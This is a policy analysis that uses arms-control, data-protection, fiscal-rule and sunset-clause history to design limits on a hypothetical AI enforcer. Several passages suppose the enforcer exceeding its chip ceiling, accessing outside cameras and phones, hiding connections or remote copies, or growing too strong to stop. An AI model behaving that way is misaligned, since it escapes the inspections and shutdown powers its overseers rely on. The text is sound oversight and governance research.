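The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to photograph military forces, but limits how often they can fly and how much detail their sensors can capture. The text in Global Affairs Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) permits four kinds of sensor. Photographic and video cameras may have a resolution no better than 30 centimetres, infrared scanners 50 centimetres and radar 3 metres. The aircraft may not collect radio or other electronic signals. Members can allow new kinds of sensor, or better ones, only by consensus in a commission where every member has a seat.

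Much of the enforcement is physical. Specialists inspect the aircraft and its sensors before a flight. Covers block the sensors on the way to the observed country, and only somebody outside the aircraft can remove the covers. The observed country puts its own monitors on board, and both sides are present when the crew seals the film. A camera captures more detail from lower down, so the observed country can forbid the use of a sensor if the aircraft drops below that sensor's minimum height.

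Under the Open Skies Treaty, each country must also accept a yearly quota of flights and can't conduct more than it accepts. Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021) lists the quotas as 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and two for Portugal. No country may take more than half of another's quota. An enforcer's inspections could have a similar rule, such as a maximum share for any one country or laboratory.

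Members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019. *Open Skies Treaty* (Bell and Wier, 2019) reports that no member tried to use prohibited technology on a flight. The main dispute about sensors arose when Russia replaced film with digital cameras. According to Brookings' *The case for Open Skies*, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that digital techniques gave Russia a significant advantage. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that the 30-centimetre limit applied to film and digital cameras alike. In September 2018 the United States refused to certify a Russian aircraft with a new digital camera, then reversed the decision several days later, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight* (2019). American officials had already examined the equipment and found it within the rules.

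Russia was right under the treaty's terms. But the American worry applies more strongly to an AI enforcer, because a limit on each picture doesn't limit what good software can extract from thousands of them.

The United States left the treaty on 22 November 2020, and its complaints were about limited access, not about cameras that saw too much. Russia had refused flights near its border with two regions of Georgia that it occupies, and Janes reports that Washington also objected to restrictions on using an airfield in occupied Crimea. Bell and Wier describe another American complaint, about Kaliningrad, a piece of Russian territory on the Baltic where Russia had cut the permitted flight distance to 500 kilometres.

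Russia's reasons had more to do with data. Graef explains in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that Moscow wanted the remaining members to promise in writing not to give the United States information from flights over Russia. The treaty already restricted the data to the treaty's purposes, but Russia evidently didn't trust that. In December 2020 it gave the other members about ten days to accept legally binding terms, and 16 European members rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking. Russia left a year later, on 18 December 2021. This was an example of the copying problem, since limits on cameras don't control where an ally sends the photographs.

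So the treaty broke down even though its sensor limits had not failed, and the other 32 members still apply those limits. RTV Slon's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* (2026) describes a Romanian-led flight over Bosnia and Herzegovina, planned for September 2026, with local specialists inspecting the certified sensors beforehand. But almost a third of all flights used to go over Russia and Belarus, and the treaty has lost much of its purpose without those flights.

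Like the test-ban list, the resolution limit required its members to give up little. By 2017 companies were selling satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Open Skies Treaty*, 2017), so anybody who wanted sharper pictures could buy them.

### Europol's stored data

Europol, the European Union's police agency, already had data it wasn't supposed to keep. National police forces send it large collections of files, such as those from seized phones and computers. Its rules allowed it to process information only about certain groups, such as suspects, witnesses and victims, so the people in each collection had to be sorted into those groups. Riehle (2022), in *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol*, explains that some collections were so large that this sorting didn't happen.

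The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that oversees EU bodies, opened an inquiry in April 2019 and admonished Europol in September 2020. Europol took some measures but didn't fully comply. On 3 January 2022 the EDPS (2022) ordered it to erase data about people with no established link to a crime. The order gave Europol six months to sort each new collection and a year to deal with the data it already held. Privacy-Web, citing The Guardian, reports that Europol's database holds at least four petabytes (4,000 terabytes).

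Europol objected that the order would damage its ability to analyse large datasets for national police. Ylva Johansson, the EU home affairs commissioner, called the potential risk "huge", according to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022).

Legislators settled the matter through a new mandate for Europol that they were already negotiating. Regulation 2022/991 gave the agency up to 18 months to sort a collection, extendable to three years. It took effect on 28 June 2022, half a year before the deadline for deleting the older data, and created a way for Europol to keep using them. The supervisor asked the EU's General Court to annul those provisions, but the court dismissed the case as inadmissible in September 2023. In 2025 legislators agreed to expand Europol's mandate again, giving it a larger role against migrant smuggling,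 and the European Commission announced that it would propose a broader overhaul in 2026.

The watchdog found the breach, warned Europol and issued a binding order, but the limit failed because the people who could rewrite it sided with the agency. National police forces supplied the data and wanted the analysis, and their governments sit in the Council, one of the two bodies that pass EU laws. Limits on an AI enforcer would be vulnerable in the same way if the governments that benefit from its surveillance could also relax them.

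### Toll, census and tax records

Germany has kept its police from using lorry toll data, although they want it. Since January 2005 it has charged lorries by the kilometre, using a system that records where they drive. In 2003, a local court in Gummersbach decided that investigators could demand such data. Parliament responded in 2004 with a stricter rule that forbids any transfer, use or seizure of the toll data under other laws, with no exception for serious crimes.

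In 2005, German interior minister Wolfgang Schäuble proposed an exception to the bar on police use of motorway toll records. The head of the Federal Criminal Police Office asked for one again in 2013, after a lorry driver had spent years shooting at other vehicles on the motorways. Both attempts failed. Police caught the gunman by installing their own number-plate readers, so the limit protected the toll records but did not prevent surveillance of the roads.

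American census answers were also confidential, under a law of 1929. In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the Secretary of Commerce give them to other agencies for use in the war, a power that lapsed in 1947. The researchers Margo Anderson and William Seltzer later found that in 1943 the Census Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, DC.

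The bureau had also helped the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast by supplying counts for small areas, down to city blocks. The confidentiality law didn't prevent this, because the tables named nobody. An enforcer that received only totals could do similar harm if the areas were small enough, so output privacy matters even when no individual record is released.

Congress tightened the rules on tax records in 1976, after President Nixon tried to use the records against his opponents. Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax records confidential but lists many exceptions, including one for criminal investigations outside tax law. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement to use that exception to find immigrants who had stayed after being ordered to leave. Immigration officials asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and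 in August the IRS supplied about 47,000.

Courts have ruled differently on the arrangement. One federal judge refused to block the agreement in May 2025. Another halted the sharing in November, and in February 2026 she found that the tax agency had broken the law more than 42,000 times by releasing addresses without first getting the information the exception requires. That same month, an appeals court in the earlier case declined to block the agreement. The statute had not changed, but two departments had read an exception broadly, and the tax agency had released the addresses months before a judge intervened.

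### Why some limits lasted

| Case | Where the extra information was | Another way to get it | Who could loosen the limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban network | Not collected | National sensors and satellites | Treaty members, by amendment | List intact; treaty not in force |
| Open Skies | Not collected | Satellites | All members, by consensus | Sensor limits intact; two main powers left |
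| Europol | On its own servers | Analysis by national police | EU legislators | Loosened within six months |
| German toll data | With the toll system | Police number-plate readers | Parliament | Still closed after repeated requests |
| US census | In the bureau's files | Few equivalents | Congress | Opened from 1942 to 1947 |
| US tax records | In the tax agency's files | Other government records, less complete | Congress, or officials who stretched an exception | Addresses shared; courts divided |

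In these cases, limits on what an institution could collect held better than limits on what it could do with data it already had. Exceeding the test-ban list or the Open Skies resolution limit would have required new equipment and the agreement of other countries, while opening an existing file requires only a signature. Opening a file also produces results at once, which makes it more tempting in an emergency, when governments are most willing to expand investigators' powers, as they did for nuclear inspectors after 1991.

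The German toll data are the exception, because the system stores them but the police still can't have them. The wording of the law probably helped, since a complete bar leaves officials no exception to widen, whereas the American tax agreement began with an existing one. Europol held its data on its own machines, but the toll system belongs to a different part of government from the police, so somebody else would have to break the law to hand the data over.

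Less encouragingly, the limits that lasted may have survived because they didn't matter much. In all three cases, the people who wanted more information could get it elsewhere, from satellites, national sensors or their own number-plate readers. An AI enforcer would probably have no other source. If its founding law barred it from reading bank records and no other body was looking for secret chip purchases, every missed purchase would become an argument for lifting the bar. Governments could provide another source by continuing to run their own intelligence services and passing on specific warnings, provided the founding law limited what they could pass on.

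Each member of Open Skies was also both watching and being watched, so a country that asked for sharper cameras knew that others would point them back at it. An enforcer would lack this restraint, because the people it watches can't watch it in return. Its founders could recover some of the restraint by requiring consent before anyone adds a sensor or a source of data. The consent would come from representatives of those with most to lose from closer observation, such as small countries or the laboratories themselves.

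A ceiling on observation would be harder to audit than one on chips. Large fleets of chips need buildings and power lines, but the world is full of cameras and phones that belong to other people. An enforcer able to break into them wouldn't need sensors of its own, so the list has to cover what the enforcer can access as well as what it owns. Governments could check this by letting information into its data centres only through a few gateways that they operate, with a record of every source. Inspectors could then compare that record with the list, much as they inspect an Open Skies aircraft before it takes off. They would also have to search for hidden connections and make sure that the enforcer's robots and remote copies didn't keep data of their own.

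## Have legal caps on budgets and size held?

Six cases are too few to show how often limits last. Public finance provides a larger sample, because governments have capped their own deficits, debts and spending for decades. Economists call these caps fiscal rules. Like a ceiling on chips, a fiscal rule is a number that outsiders can compare with what happened.

### How often governments keep their own rules

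The International Monetary Fund (IMF) keeps the widest record of fiscal rules. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counts 122 economies with at least one rule at the end of 2024, and an average of 2.8 rules each. From 2009 to 2019, about 60 per cent of advanced economies and 40 per cent of emerging and developing ones broke their debt rules. About 20 per cent of advanced economies and 40 per cent of emerging ones broke their deficit limits. *Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) puts average compliance at about 60 per cent.

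These rates depend on what counts as a breach. The IMF's simplest measure only compares the deficit or debt with its limit. Another measure treats a government as compliant if it has suspended the rule under an escape clause. This can excuse long breaches, because many escape clauses don't specify how long a suspension may last. Acalin and colleagues found that governments often extended suspensions by three or four years, even after the emergency had passed. Four years after the pandemic, about 40 per cent of advanced economies and 60 per cent of developing ones were still over their deficit limits, typically by 2 to 2.5 per cent of GDP.

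Alonso and colleagues report that more than two-thirds of countries with fiscal rules changed at least one between 2020 and 2024, and that nearly half of the countries loosened their targets.

The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* covers EU members from 1998 to 2025. It checks whether each country met limits such as a deficit within 3 per cent of GDP, without allowing for the many legal exceptions. Up to 2021, members complied in just over half of cases. Countries with low debt complied in 67 per cent of cases, but those with very high debt, where the EU most needed the rules to work, complied in only 33 per cent.

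EU countries also tended to use up the margin of tolerance they were given. After 2011 the EU treated a country as broadly compliant if it missed certain targets by up to 0.5 per cent of GDP, and the average miss then settled close to 0.5 per cent. If inspectors allowed a 2 per cent counting error on an AI enforcer's cap of 100,000 chips, they should expect the enforcer to have 102,000.

In *When and why do countries break their national fiscal rules?*, Reuter (2017) studied which features go with compliance across 51 national rules in 20 EU countries between 1995 and 2015. Governments kept the rules in 51 per cent of the years observed.

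| Kind of rule | Share of years in which governments kept it |
|---|---|
| Limit on debt | 88% |
| Limit on spending | 45% |
| Limit on the deficit | 35% |
| In the constitution | 53% |
| In ordinary law | 51% |
| In a coalition agreement | 56% |
| Political promise only | 43% |
| Automatic correction or sanctions | 61% |
| No consequence set in advance | 43% |

The high figure for debt is weaker evidence than it looks. Nine of the 11 debt rules belonged to formerly communist countries, and quantities that build up over time, such as debt, were on average much further from their limits than yearly deficits or spending. A government with plenty of room below its cap can comply without trying. Similarly, if an AI enforcer stayed under a generous chip ceiling for its first five years, that would be little evidence that the ceiling could restrain it.

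Putting a rule in the constitution barely helped. When Reuter adjusted for other differences between rules and countries, higher legal status was associated with lower compliance. One possible reason is that parties feel more committed to an agreement they have just negotiated than to a law they inherited. This is discouraging for a founding law, because later parties will inherit it. Independent monitoring and enforcement were associated with better compliance, as were systems that warn of a breach while there is still time to prevent it. The chance of compliance was about 29 percentage points higher with such a warning system.

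### Do the caps cause the restraint?

A country that complies with its deficit rule might have kept its deficit low anyway. Suppose ten governments would run deficits of 1 per cent of GDP with or without a law, and ten others would run deficits of 4 per cent. If only the first ten adopt a cap of 2 per cent, every capped country will comply and borrow a quarter as much, as a share of GDP, as the others, even though the cap has changed nothing.

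Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter (2018), in *Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?*, combined 30 studies to see how much the selection problem matters. At face value, the studies show that rules restrain budgets. But the effect is much weaker after accounting for selection, and there are signs that studies finding an effect were more likely to be published. Correcting for both biases leaves the measured effect below the usual level of statistical significance.

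Other work is more favourable to fiscal rules. *Do fiscal rules cause budgetary outcomes?* used Swiss regional data and tried to account for voters' fiscal preferences, using an index of those preferences and, in a separate test, allowing for a shift when women gained the vote. Fiscal rules still had a significant effect on budget balances. A survey of recent research, *The Economic Consequences of Fiscal Rules* (2023), concludes that rules reduce deficits, public spending and borrowing costs.

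A rule may also do some good when a government breaks it. *National numerical fiscal rules* (Reuter, 2015) tracked the gap between budgets and their limits under 23 rules in 11 EU countries, and a later paper by Reuter concludes that rules can have economic effects without full compliance. For example, a finance ministry that overshoots by 1 per cent instead of 3 has still borrowed less. Partial compliance is less reassuring with an AI enforcer, because people might get only one chance to stop one that had grown too strong.

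### Spending limits in American states

Most fiscal rules are limits that governments place on themselves. The founders of an enforcer would be limiting somebody else, so a closer comparison is with American voters who cap the budgets of politicians they distrust. By 2020, 31 states had some limit on taxes or spending, according to the Tax Policy Center's *What are tax and expenditure limits?*

In *For Whom the TEL Tolls*, Kousser, McCubbins and Moule tested 20 spending limits and seven revenue limits with data from 1969 to 2000. They compared the change in states that adopted a limit with the change over the same period in states that didn't, which removes permanent differences between thrifty and free-spending states. They found no statistically significant effect overall. When they studied each state separately, only Colorado's spending limit clearly reduced state and local spending, and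 none of the revenue limits reduced revenue. One success in 20 is about what chance would produce at their significance level, though they didn't think Colorado's result was luck.

In five other states, the pattern of spending shifted around the time the limit passed, at least a year before it took effect. An earlier tax revolt may have caused both the shift and the limit in those states. That would also explain why earlier studies found that limits work.

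Politicians found ways round many limits. California's 1979 limit covered only spending paid for by taxes, so the state could freely spend what it raised from charges and fees. These rose from 23 per cent of its revenue in 1979 to almost 32 per cent in 1994. The share also rose in states without limits, but less steeply. However, a 1978 property tax cut had already given California a reason to look for other income. The share from charges rose in 20 of 23 states with limits, but the rise was statistically significant in only five.

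Colorado's limit, passed in 1992, closed most of these gaps. It is part of the state constitution, applies to both state and local government, and requires a popular vote for any tax increase. The legislature still avoided part of the limit by giving higher-education money to students as vouchers, which the students then paid to the universities. By 2005 the state faced such severe cuts that a Republican governor backed a five-year suspension of the limit, which 52 per cent of voters approved.

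Even Colorado's apparent success is in doubt. Eliason and Lutz (2018), in *Can fiscal rules constrain the size of government?*, compared the state with a weighted mix of other states. They found no evidence that the limit had changed taxes or spending, and could rule out a large reduction. They concluded that politicians and voters had partly evaded the limit, and that it partly reflected the size of government Coloradans already wanted. But in the wider literature, the Tax Policy Center reports, newer and more rigorous studies find that limits can slow government growth in some circumstances.

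These averages include many kinds of failure. Individual cases show how caps fail, and an enforcer's founders would have to guard against each kind separately.

### The limit that always rises

The US debt limit caps how much the federal government may owe. Congress first set an overall limit in 1939, at $45 billion. The limit rose from less than $1 trillion to nearly $3 trillion in the 1980s, then doubled in each of the next two decades, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Ceiling Q&A*. In July 2025 Congress raised it by $5 trillion, to $41.1 trillion.

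The debt limit has not held because it applies only after Congress has set taxes and spending in other laws. The Treasury borrows to cover the difference, and when the debt reaches the limit, Congress has to either raise the limit or fail to pay for spending it has already approved.

Since 2013 Congress has mostly suspended the debt limit for a period instead of setting a new figure. The Congressional Research Service explains that after the 2023 suspension, the restored limit was high enough to cover whatever the government had borrowed in the meantime. A limit reset this way follows the debt, and an enforcer's ceiling would be just as weak if it were suspended in an emergency and then reset to the number of chips in use when the emergency ended.

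Total federal debt passed $40 trillion in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *US debt tops $40tn threshold after doubling up under Trump and Biden* (2026). The Bipartisan Policy Center, a research group in Washington, expects the government to reach the debt limit again in February or March 2027. Rainey (2026), in *US Will Hit Debt Limit Again in Early 2027*, describes how the Treasury could then keep paying its bills until about October by delaying certain payments, such as those into retirement funds.

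The US debt limit has had some value in bargaining, since deals to raise or suspend it produced new caps on yearly spending in 2011 and 2023. But the founders of an AI enforcer would repeat its flaw if they assigned the enforcer's duties in one process and its chips in another. They could avoid this by requiring every proposal for a new duty to state how many chips it needs, and by refusing any that would take the total over the ceiling.

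### Spending caps and their exemptions

Congress had already tried capping spending itself in the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990, which limited discretionary spending, the part of the federal budget that Congress votes on each year. If Congress went over the cap, automatic cuts would bring spending back down. Congress extended the caps in 1993 and 1997, and they held for most of the decade. Discretionary spending fell from nearly 9 per cent of GDP in 1991 to about 6 per cent in 1999, though the end of the Cold War made it much easier to cut military spending.

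In 1998 the federal government ran its first surplus since 1969, which seemed to remove the reason for the caps. Congress began to freely use an exemption for emergencies. It classed $4.5 billion for the 2000 census as emergency spending, even though the Constitution requires a census every ten years. It then raised the 2001 cap sharply and let the system expire in 2002.

A long period of success could weaken an enforcer's ceiling in the same way. After 20 peaceful years, few officials would remember why the founders feared the enforcer, and better software would have made its chips far more capable.

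The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped discretionary spending for another ten years. This time the main gap existed from the start, because the caps didn't apply to Overseas Contingency Operations, a separate account for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon was already using war funding for ordinary costs, and the caps gave it a stronger reason to continue. In 2018 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that more than $50 billion a year of war funding had gone to lasting activities since 2006.

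The Trump administration's budget request for 2020 used the exemption openly. It kept the regular defence budget within the cap and asked for about $165 billion for the war account, of which about $98 billion was for regular costs. Congress rejected this and raised the caps instead. Together with three earlier deals, this meant Congress had raised the caps for every year from 2014 to 2021.

Raising a cap at least requires a public vote. Off-budget spending lets the real total grow without changing the cap, so anyone who checks only the cap will see nothing wrong. An enforcer limited to 100,000 chips, but with a separate, unlimited reserve for emergencies, would have no real ceiling if it or its sponsors could decide what counted as an emergency.

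### Germany, Japan and Switzerland

Germany put its debt brake into the constitution in 2009. Its main federal rule limits the structural deficit (the deficit after removing the effects of booms and recessions) to 0.35 per cent of GDP, or about €15 billion for an economy of €4.3 trillion. Reuter lists the brake as applying from 2011, although the government had until 2016 to reach the full target. Changing the brake requires a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament.

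Germany suspended its constitutional limit on government borrowing, the debt brake, during the pandemic and again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That year parliament also amended the constitution to create a €100 billion fund for the armed forces outside the limit. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court struck down a less open way around the limit, the government's transfer of €60 billion in unused pandemic borrowing to a climate fund. The dispute over how to fill the resulting budget gap helped to bring down the governing coalition a year later.

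The court enforced the debt brake effectively, but a large majority in parliament could still change it. On 4 March 2025, amid doubts about whether the United States would still defend Europe, the parties negotiating a new government announced a plan to loosen it. Both houses had approved the plan by 21 March. The outgoing parliament voted on it because its opponents would have had enough seats to block it in the newly elected one. The amendment exempts defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP, with no upper limit, and creates a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects.

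Germany took 17 days to add an unlimited exemption for security spending to one of the world's most firmly entrenched budget rules. Almost everything an AI enforcer does would count as security, so a similar exemption in the enforcer's founding law would effectively remove its ceiling.

Japan had a much weaker limit that lasted much longer. In 1976 the cabinet decided to keep defence spending within 1 per cent of national output. This wasn't a law, and the cabinet could drop it at any time. Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone's government dropped it in January 1987, with a budget that exceeded the limit by only a few thousandths of a percentage point. Yet for more than 30 years afterwards, Japanese governments kept defence spending close to 1 per cent.

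The norm had support apart from its wording, because many voters disliked military spending and the United States had promised to defend Japan. In December 2022, with China and North Korea looking more dangerous, the government set a target of 2 per cent by fiscal 2027. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi brought the target forward to fiscal 2025 and met it with an extra budget. The government also counts more types of spending towards the new target, including coast guard spending, so the old and new percentages aren't strictly comparable.

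Switzerland's debt brake, an indexed ceiling on government spending, has lasted since 2003. It limits spending to expected revenue multiplied by a factor that rises when the economy is below its long-run trend. With revenue of 80 billion francs and an economy 2 per cent below trend, the government may spend about 81.6 billion. In a boom it has to spend less than it collects. Any overspending is recorded in a special account, and later budgets have to make up for it.

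The Swiss formula has an escape clause too. Parliament can approve extraordinary spending if a majority of all the members of each house agree, and it approved about 30 billion francs this way during the pandemic. The government must pay such spending back, normally within six years, but parliament extended the deadline for the pandemic debts to 2035. The ordinary limit survived, and in June 2024 the upper house rejected a plan to spend 15 billion francs on the army and Ukraine outside it.

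Existing public support for fiscal restraint probably explains part of this success, since 85 per cent of Swiss voters approved the debt brake in 2001. Switzerland also hasn't faced a threat like the one that changed minds in Germany. An enforcer's founders could still copy the repayment rule. If the enforcer ran 20,000 chips above its ceiling for six months in an emergency, it would later have to run 20,000 below the ceiling for six months. That would limit its total computing over the years but, like a yearly allowance, would still permit a dangerous burst.

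### Nuclear inspectors on a fixed budget

A legislature that caps its own spending can usually find more money when it wants to, but an agency that can't raise taxes has to stay within its cap. The agency's cap may therefore hold while its work suffers.

From the mid-1980s to 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was under a policy of zero real growth, and its regular budget rose little faster than inflation. The large contributors insisted on this policy, as they did at other UN organisations, although no treaty required it.

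The agency's duties grew anyway. After the 1991 Gulf War its inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. They also checked South Africa's account of the bombs it had dismantled and challenged North Korea's declaration about its plutonium. The break-up of the Soviet Union added new countries with nuclear sites. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement that gave inspectors wider access to places and information, which also gave them more to examine. The same governments controlled both the duties and the budget, and they found it easier to agree on a new duty than on a bigger contribution.

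Nobody has a single good measure of that workload. If the workload grew by 3 per cent a year for 18 years, funding per unit of work would have fallen by about 41 per cent.

The agency coped partly by becoming more efficient. It installed cameras that run without an inspector present and reduced routine visits to countries where it had found no sign of hidden activity. Supporters of a tight cap would predict this benefit, and it counts against Niskanen's view that a bureau always gets the budget it wants.

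The agency also relied on voluntary contributions, with the United States giving the most. When Iran accepted new limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, the agency estimated that checking them would cost €9.2 million a year, and its director general had to ask members for extra money. A voluntary donor can choose which work to support and can stop paying. The equivalent for an AI enforcer would be a government lending it a data centre for one kind of search. The enforcer's founders should forbid donors from choosing how it uses their chips, and all borrowed chips would count towards its ceiling.

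Members finally agreed to a real increase in 2003, mostly for inspections. In 2008 a commission led by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, recommended doubling the agency's budget by 2020, but members did not do so. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the agency from 1997 to 2009, used to compare its inspection budget with the budget of the Vienna police.

It is hard to name a weapons programme that inspectors missed for lack of money. They missed Iraq's before 1991 mainly because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. The budget freeze clearly made the agency more dependent on donors, but there is only weak evidence that it let anybody build a bomb.

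A budget cap would also affect an AI enforcer differently from one that relies on human inspectors. Inspectors' salaries tend to rise faster than prices, so a fixed real budget pays for fewer of them over time, whereas computing gets cheaper. If the price of a given amount of compute halved every two years, the same budget would buy 32 times as much after ten years. Holding the budget to zero real growth would hardly restrain an enforcer that spent most of its money on chips, so the founders would have to cap the chips themselves.

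### When opponents lower the cap

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau polices American banks and other lenders. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, and tried to protect it from the industry's lobbyists. Most federal agencies need money from Congress every year, and the constitution forbids funding the army for more than two years at a time. The bureau instead draws what it needs from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, up to a legal maximum. The law set the maximum at 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, or about $600 million, with yearly increases for rising labour costs. By fiscal year 2025 it had reached $823 million.

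In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement, rejecting a claim by groups representing payday lenders that the constitution required yearly funding. But in July 2025 Congress cut the percentage from 12 to 6.5. On the 2025 figures, that lowered the maximum from $823 million to about $446 million. The same law raised the debt limit by $5 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service.

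Republican senators had first proposed cutting the bureau's maximum to zero. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that this didn't qualify for the budget procedure that lets a bill pass by simple majority. The version with 6.5 per cent qualified and passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

The bureau's leaders had already shown that a funding ceiling doesn't guarantee any funding. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. He then tried to dismiss most of its staff, and courts intervened. In November the Justice Department argued that the bureau could draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits, which had been zero since 2022. A federal judge rejected that argument in December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

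Niskanen worried about sponsors who pay too much for a bureau, but in this case the sponsor wanted less of the service, or none, and controlled both the cap and the choice of director. An AI enforcer would have opponents with stronger motives than a bank has. A government that hoped to invade a neighbour or build a secret rival could campaign for a smaller enforcer, and might sound like someone sincerely worried about surveillance.

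A cut as large as the bureau's would take an enforcer from 100,000 chips to about 54,000. A consumer agency can still investigate some lenders on half its budget, but an enforcer with half its chips might be unable to stop a rival at all, and the rival would need to succeed only once.

The founders could make lowering the ceiling as hard as raising it, or set a minimum that governments must fund. But people also need to be able to shrink an enforcer that has gone wrong, possibly quickly. As a compromise, inspectors could switch off chips as soon as they found evidence of a fault, while any lasting reduction would need the same consent as an increase. Opponents could still abuse the emergency power by inventing faults, so someone other than the inspectors would have to review each shutdown soon afterwards.

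The table brings the main cases together. "Held" means that the limit itself stayed in place, whether or not the result was good.

| Case | Legal form | Who could change it | How long it held | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US debt limit | Ordinary law | Congress | Never for long since 1939 | Congress raises or suspends it whenever it would block payments |
| US spending caps of 1990 | Ordinary law with automatic cuts | Congress | About eight years | False emergencies, then expiry, once the deficit had gone |
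| US spending caps of 2011 | Ordinary law with automatic cuts | Congress | About two years before the first deal to raise them | Exempt war account and repeated increases |
| Colorado's tax and spending limit | State constitution | Voters | 13 years before its suspension | Vouchers outside the limit, then a popular vote |
| German debt brake | Constitution, enforced by a court | Two-thirds of both houses | Nine years before its first suspension | Unlimited exemption for most defence spending |
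| Japan's 1 per cent defence limit | Cabinet policy, then informal norm | The cabinet | About ten years formally, 46 in practice | Government abandoned it as threats grew |
| Swiss debt brake | Constitution, with a formula | Voters and cantons | Since 2003 | Still in force, with slow repayment of pandemic spending |
| IAEA zero real growth | Policy of the main contributors | Member governments | About 18 years | Duties outgrew the budget and donors filled part of the gap |
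| US consumer bureau's funding cap | Ordinary law | Congress | 15 years | Opponents cut it by almost half |

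## Do expiry dates hold better than ceilings?

A ceiling stays in place until somebody acts to raise it, while a sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless somebody acts to keep it. The founders of an AI enforcer could use both, for example by capping it at 100,000 chips and ending its authority to run any of them after five years. Those who wanted a larger enforcer would then have to win a vote to get more chips, and those who wanted to keep the enforcer at all would have to win one every five years.

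What happens by default matters most when the voters disagree. Suppose five governments must all agree to override the default, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of wanting to keep the enforcer. If the enforcer's authority is permanent, it ends only if all five want to end it. The chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. If its authority expires unless renewed, it continues only if all five want to keep it. The chance of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

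### Why the default matters

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) explains how this works in an ordinary legislature. Legislators can extend a temporary law and repeal a permanent one, so the two differ only in what happens if legislators do nothing. But passing a bill is hard because its opponents can stop it in committee, in either house or at the president's desk. Elbridge Gerry argued in the first American Congress, during a debate on customs duties, that without an expiry date the president or a single house could block a repeal. Today, repealing a law that the president wants to keep takes two-thirds of both houses, while 41 senators can usually stop a renewal.

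Gersen divides the effort a law requires into passing it and defending it afterwards. A temporary law is usually easier to pass, since its opponents know they will get another chance, but its supporters have to pass it again later. The total effort could be more or less than for a permanent law. Temporary laws have a clearer effect on the legislative agenda. In 1992, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs. An expiry date would similarly force governments to discuss an enforcer they might prefer to ignore.

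Gersen thinks sunset clauses work best for newly recognised risks, which legislators know little about and the public fears. The clauses let legislators act at once and decide later whether to continue. Repeated votes should also make lobbyists more honest, since a legislature that discovers it was misled can punish them at the next renewal. An enforcer seeking to renew its powers would risk the same punishment, at least for claims that someone could check.

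Gersen's own case study gives this theory limited support. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers told Congress that terrorism insurance needed federal backing because private companies could insure natural disasters but not terrorism. In fact, they had struggled to insure natural disasters for 50 years and had repeatedly asked for federal backing for those too. Congress created a three-year terrorism insurance programme in 2002, and later extensions have prolonged it to the end of 2027. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, denies that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

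An expiry date may also help a power get approved, though in one experiment it swayed only some people. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,639 American adults read descriptions of proposed laws, some with a sunset clause. The clause didn't raise support overall. It made liberals more willing to back conservative laws, but had no such effect on conservatives considering liberal laws. Governments negotiating over an enforcer might behave differently from survey respondents. Still, a government that agreed to an enforcer only because of the expiry date would have made a poor bargain if renewal turned out to be routine.

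Expiry dates can also make a commitment look smaller than it is. Forecasters expected the American tax cuts of 2017 to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years with their expiry dates and $2.2 trillion without them. Critics predicted that Congress would extend the cuts, and in July 2025 it made most of the expiring income tax cuts permanent, in the same law that lowered the consumer bureau's funding cap.

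### What comes back when a power ends

Jason Oh argues in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* that whether a temporary law is renewed depends on the permanent policy that returns when it expires, and on whether key legislators can accept that policy. Suppose a government values an enforcer with 100,000 chips at 60, one with 50,000 chips at 80, and no enforcer at 0. If expiry would leave no enforcer, the government votes to renew all 100,000 chips, even though it would prefer 50,000. If expiry would reduce the enforcer to 50,000 chips, the government lets the extra 50,000 expire.

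An expiry date that would remove all protection unless governments renew it recreates the take-it-or-leave-it offer in Niskanen's model of bureaucracy, so it may restrain an enforcer less than one that would remove only part. The founders could instead have the ceiling fall by half on each expiry date unless governments vote to keep it at its current level.

### Armies on short terms

The best-known early sunset clauses applied to soldiers. After the revolution of 1688, the English Bill of Rights made it illegal to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Ordinary law did not let officers court-martial soldiers for mutiny or desertion in peacetime, so Parliament passed the first Mutiny Act in 1689 to allow it. The act lasted about seven months, and Parliament then usually renewed it for a year at a time until 1879.

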